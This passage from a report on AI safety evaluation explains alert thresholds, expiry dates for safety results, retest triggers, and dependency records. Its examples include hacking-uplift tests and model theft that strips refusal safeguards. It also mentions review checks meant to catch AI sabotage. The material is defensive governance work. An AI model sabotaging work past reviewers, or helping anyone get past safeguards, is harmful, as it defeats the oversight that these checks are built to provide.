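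They also examine how Google DeepMind applies test results to later models. If a model stays below an alert threshold, which is lower than the level that would be dangerous, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. The result therefore covers models that did not exist at the time of the test. This is reasonable only if the gap between the two thresholds is larger than any likely improvement in the meantime:

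Alert threshold = dangerous level − improvement before the next test − measurement error

In the earlier hacking example, apprentices solved 35 of 100 exercises, while non-experts solved 18 with model X and 30 with model Y. If new models help non-experts solve 1.5 more exercises each month, the developer tests every six months, and better prompting could add another five, the alert threshold is 35 − 9 − 5 = 21. Both models' scores are below 35, but only model X's is below the alert threshold.

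The average rate of improvement is a poor guide if progress comes in jumps. If one earlier generation gained 12 exercises in six months, a cautious developer would use that figure instead of the average and set the alert threshold at 18, which model X has already reached. Even then, the next jump may be larger than any past one. Testing more often helps only if the developer also tests models before staff start using them.

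### Setting an expiry date

An expiry date should be based on the margin, not on a convenient interval such as a year. The formula for falling costs gives a first estimate. If the budget limit is $10,000, the cheapest known attack costs $400,000, and costs fall 13-fold a year, the attack will come within budget in about 17 months. If the cheapest known attack costs $12,000, it will come within budget in 26 days.

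The developer then has to subtract its response time from the margin. With a 17-month margin and a six-month repair, the work has to start by month 11. Some responses take much longer. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, most organisations would take years to change a cryptographic setting across all their systems, and some equipment can never be changed. Otto considers the ability to switch algorithms a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

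Checking new evidence also takes time. Claude found the AES attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct. If other safety tests follow this pattern, a developer could retest quickly and still miss its deadline because too few people can judge the result.

If the retest date passes without a new result, the developer should stop treating the capability class as ruled out. Otherwise, the developer could keep relying on an old result by postponing the test.

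### Retest triggers and records

Capabilities can change well before an expiry date, so the developer also needs a list of events that require an earlier check. The table lists some suggested events for an AI system.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Inability claims and trials of how much the model helps people |
| The model gets a new tool, a longer memory or wider permissions | Claims that depend on what it can reach, and combinations with human partners |
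| Somebody publishes a cheaper attack or a better way of eliciting a model's abilities | Every class that can now afford or use it |
| The price of equally capable models falls tenfold | Classes defined by money, and estimates of the number of attempts |
| Reviewers have to check much more work | Claims that people would notice sabotage |
| An attack succeeds or nearly succeeds | Every result that shares an assumption with the one that failed |

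The developer can only use such a list if it has recorded what each result depends on. For each class, the record should give the system version, the date, the boundary, the margin, and any other results that rely on this one. Suppose a developer has shown that outsiders with less than $10,000 cannot steal its model, and that novices cannot get dangerous help from the model because its safeguards refuse. If a new attack lets someone steal the model for $5,000, the claim about novices is in doubt too, because a thief could remove the safeguards and share the copy. The tests on novices may have been accurate, but they only covered people who used the model through the developer. Without a record of that link, the developer might repair the claim about theft and leave the claim about novices unchanged.

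Some decisions leave no chance to act on a failed retest. In the case they built for an imaginary robot maker, Barrett and colleagues consider AI-written code that is already in shipped products. Withdrawing the AI agent that wrote it would not remove the code from customers' robots. Open-weight models raise the same problem. Before releasing one, the developer has to judge the release against the attackers who may exist throughout its lifetime, as with encrypted data that an attacker has recorded.
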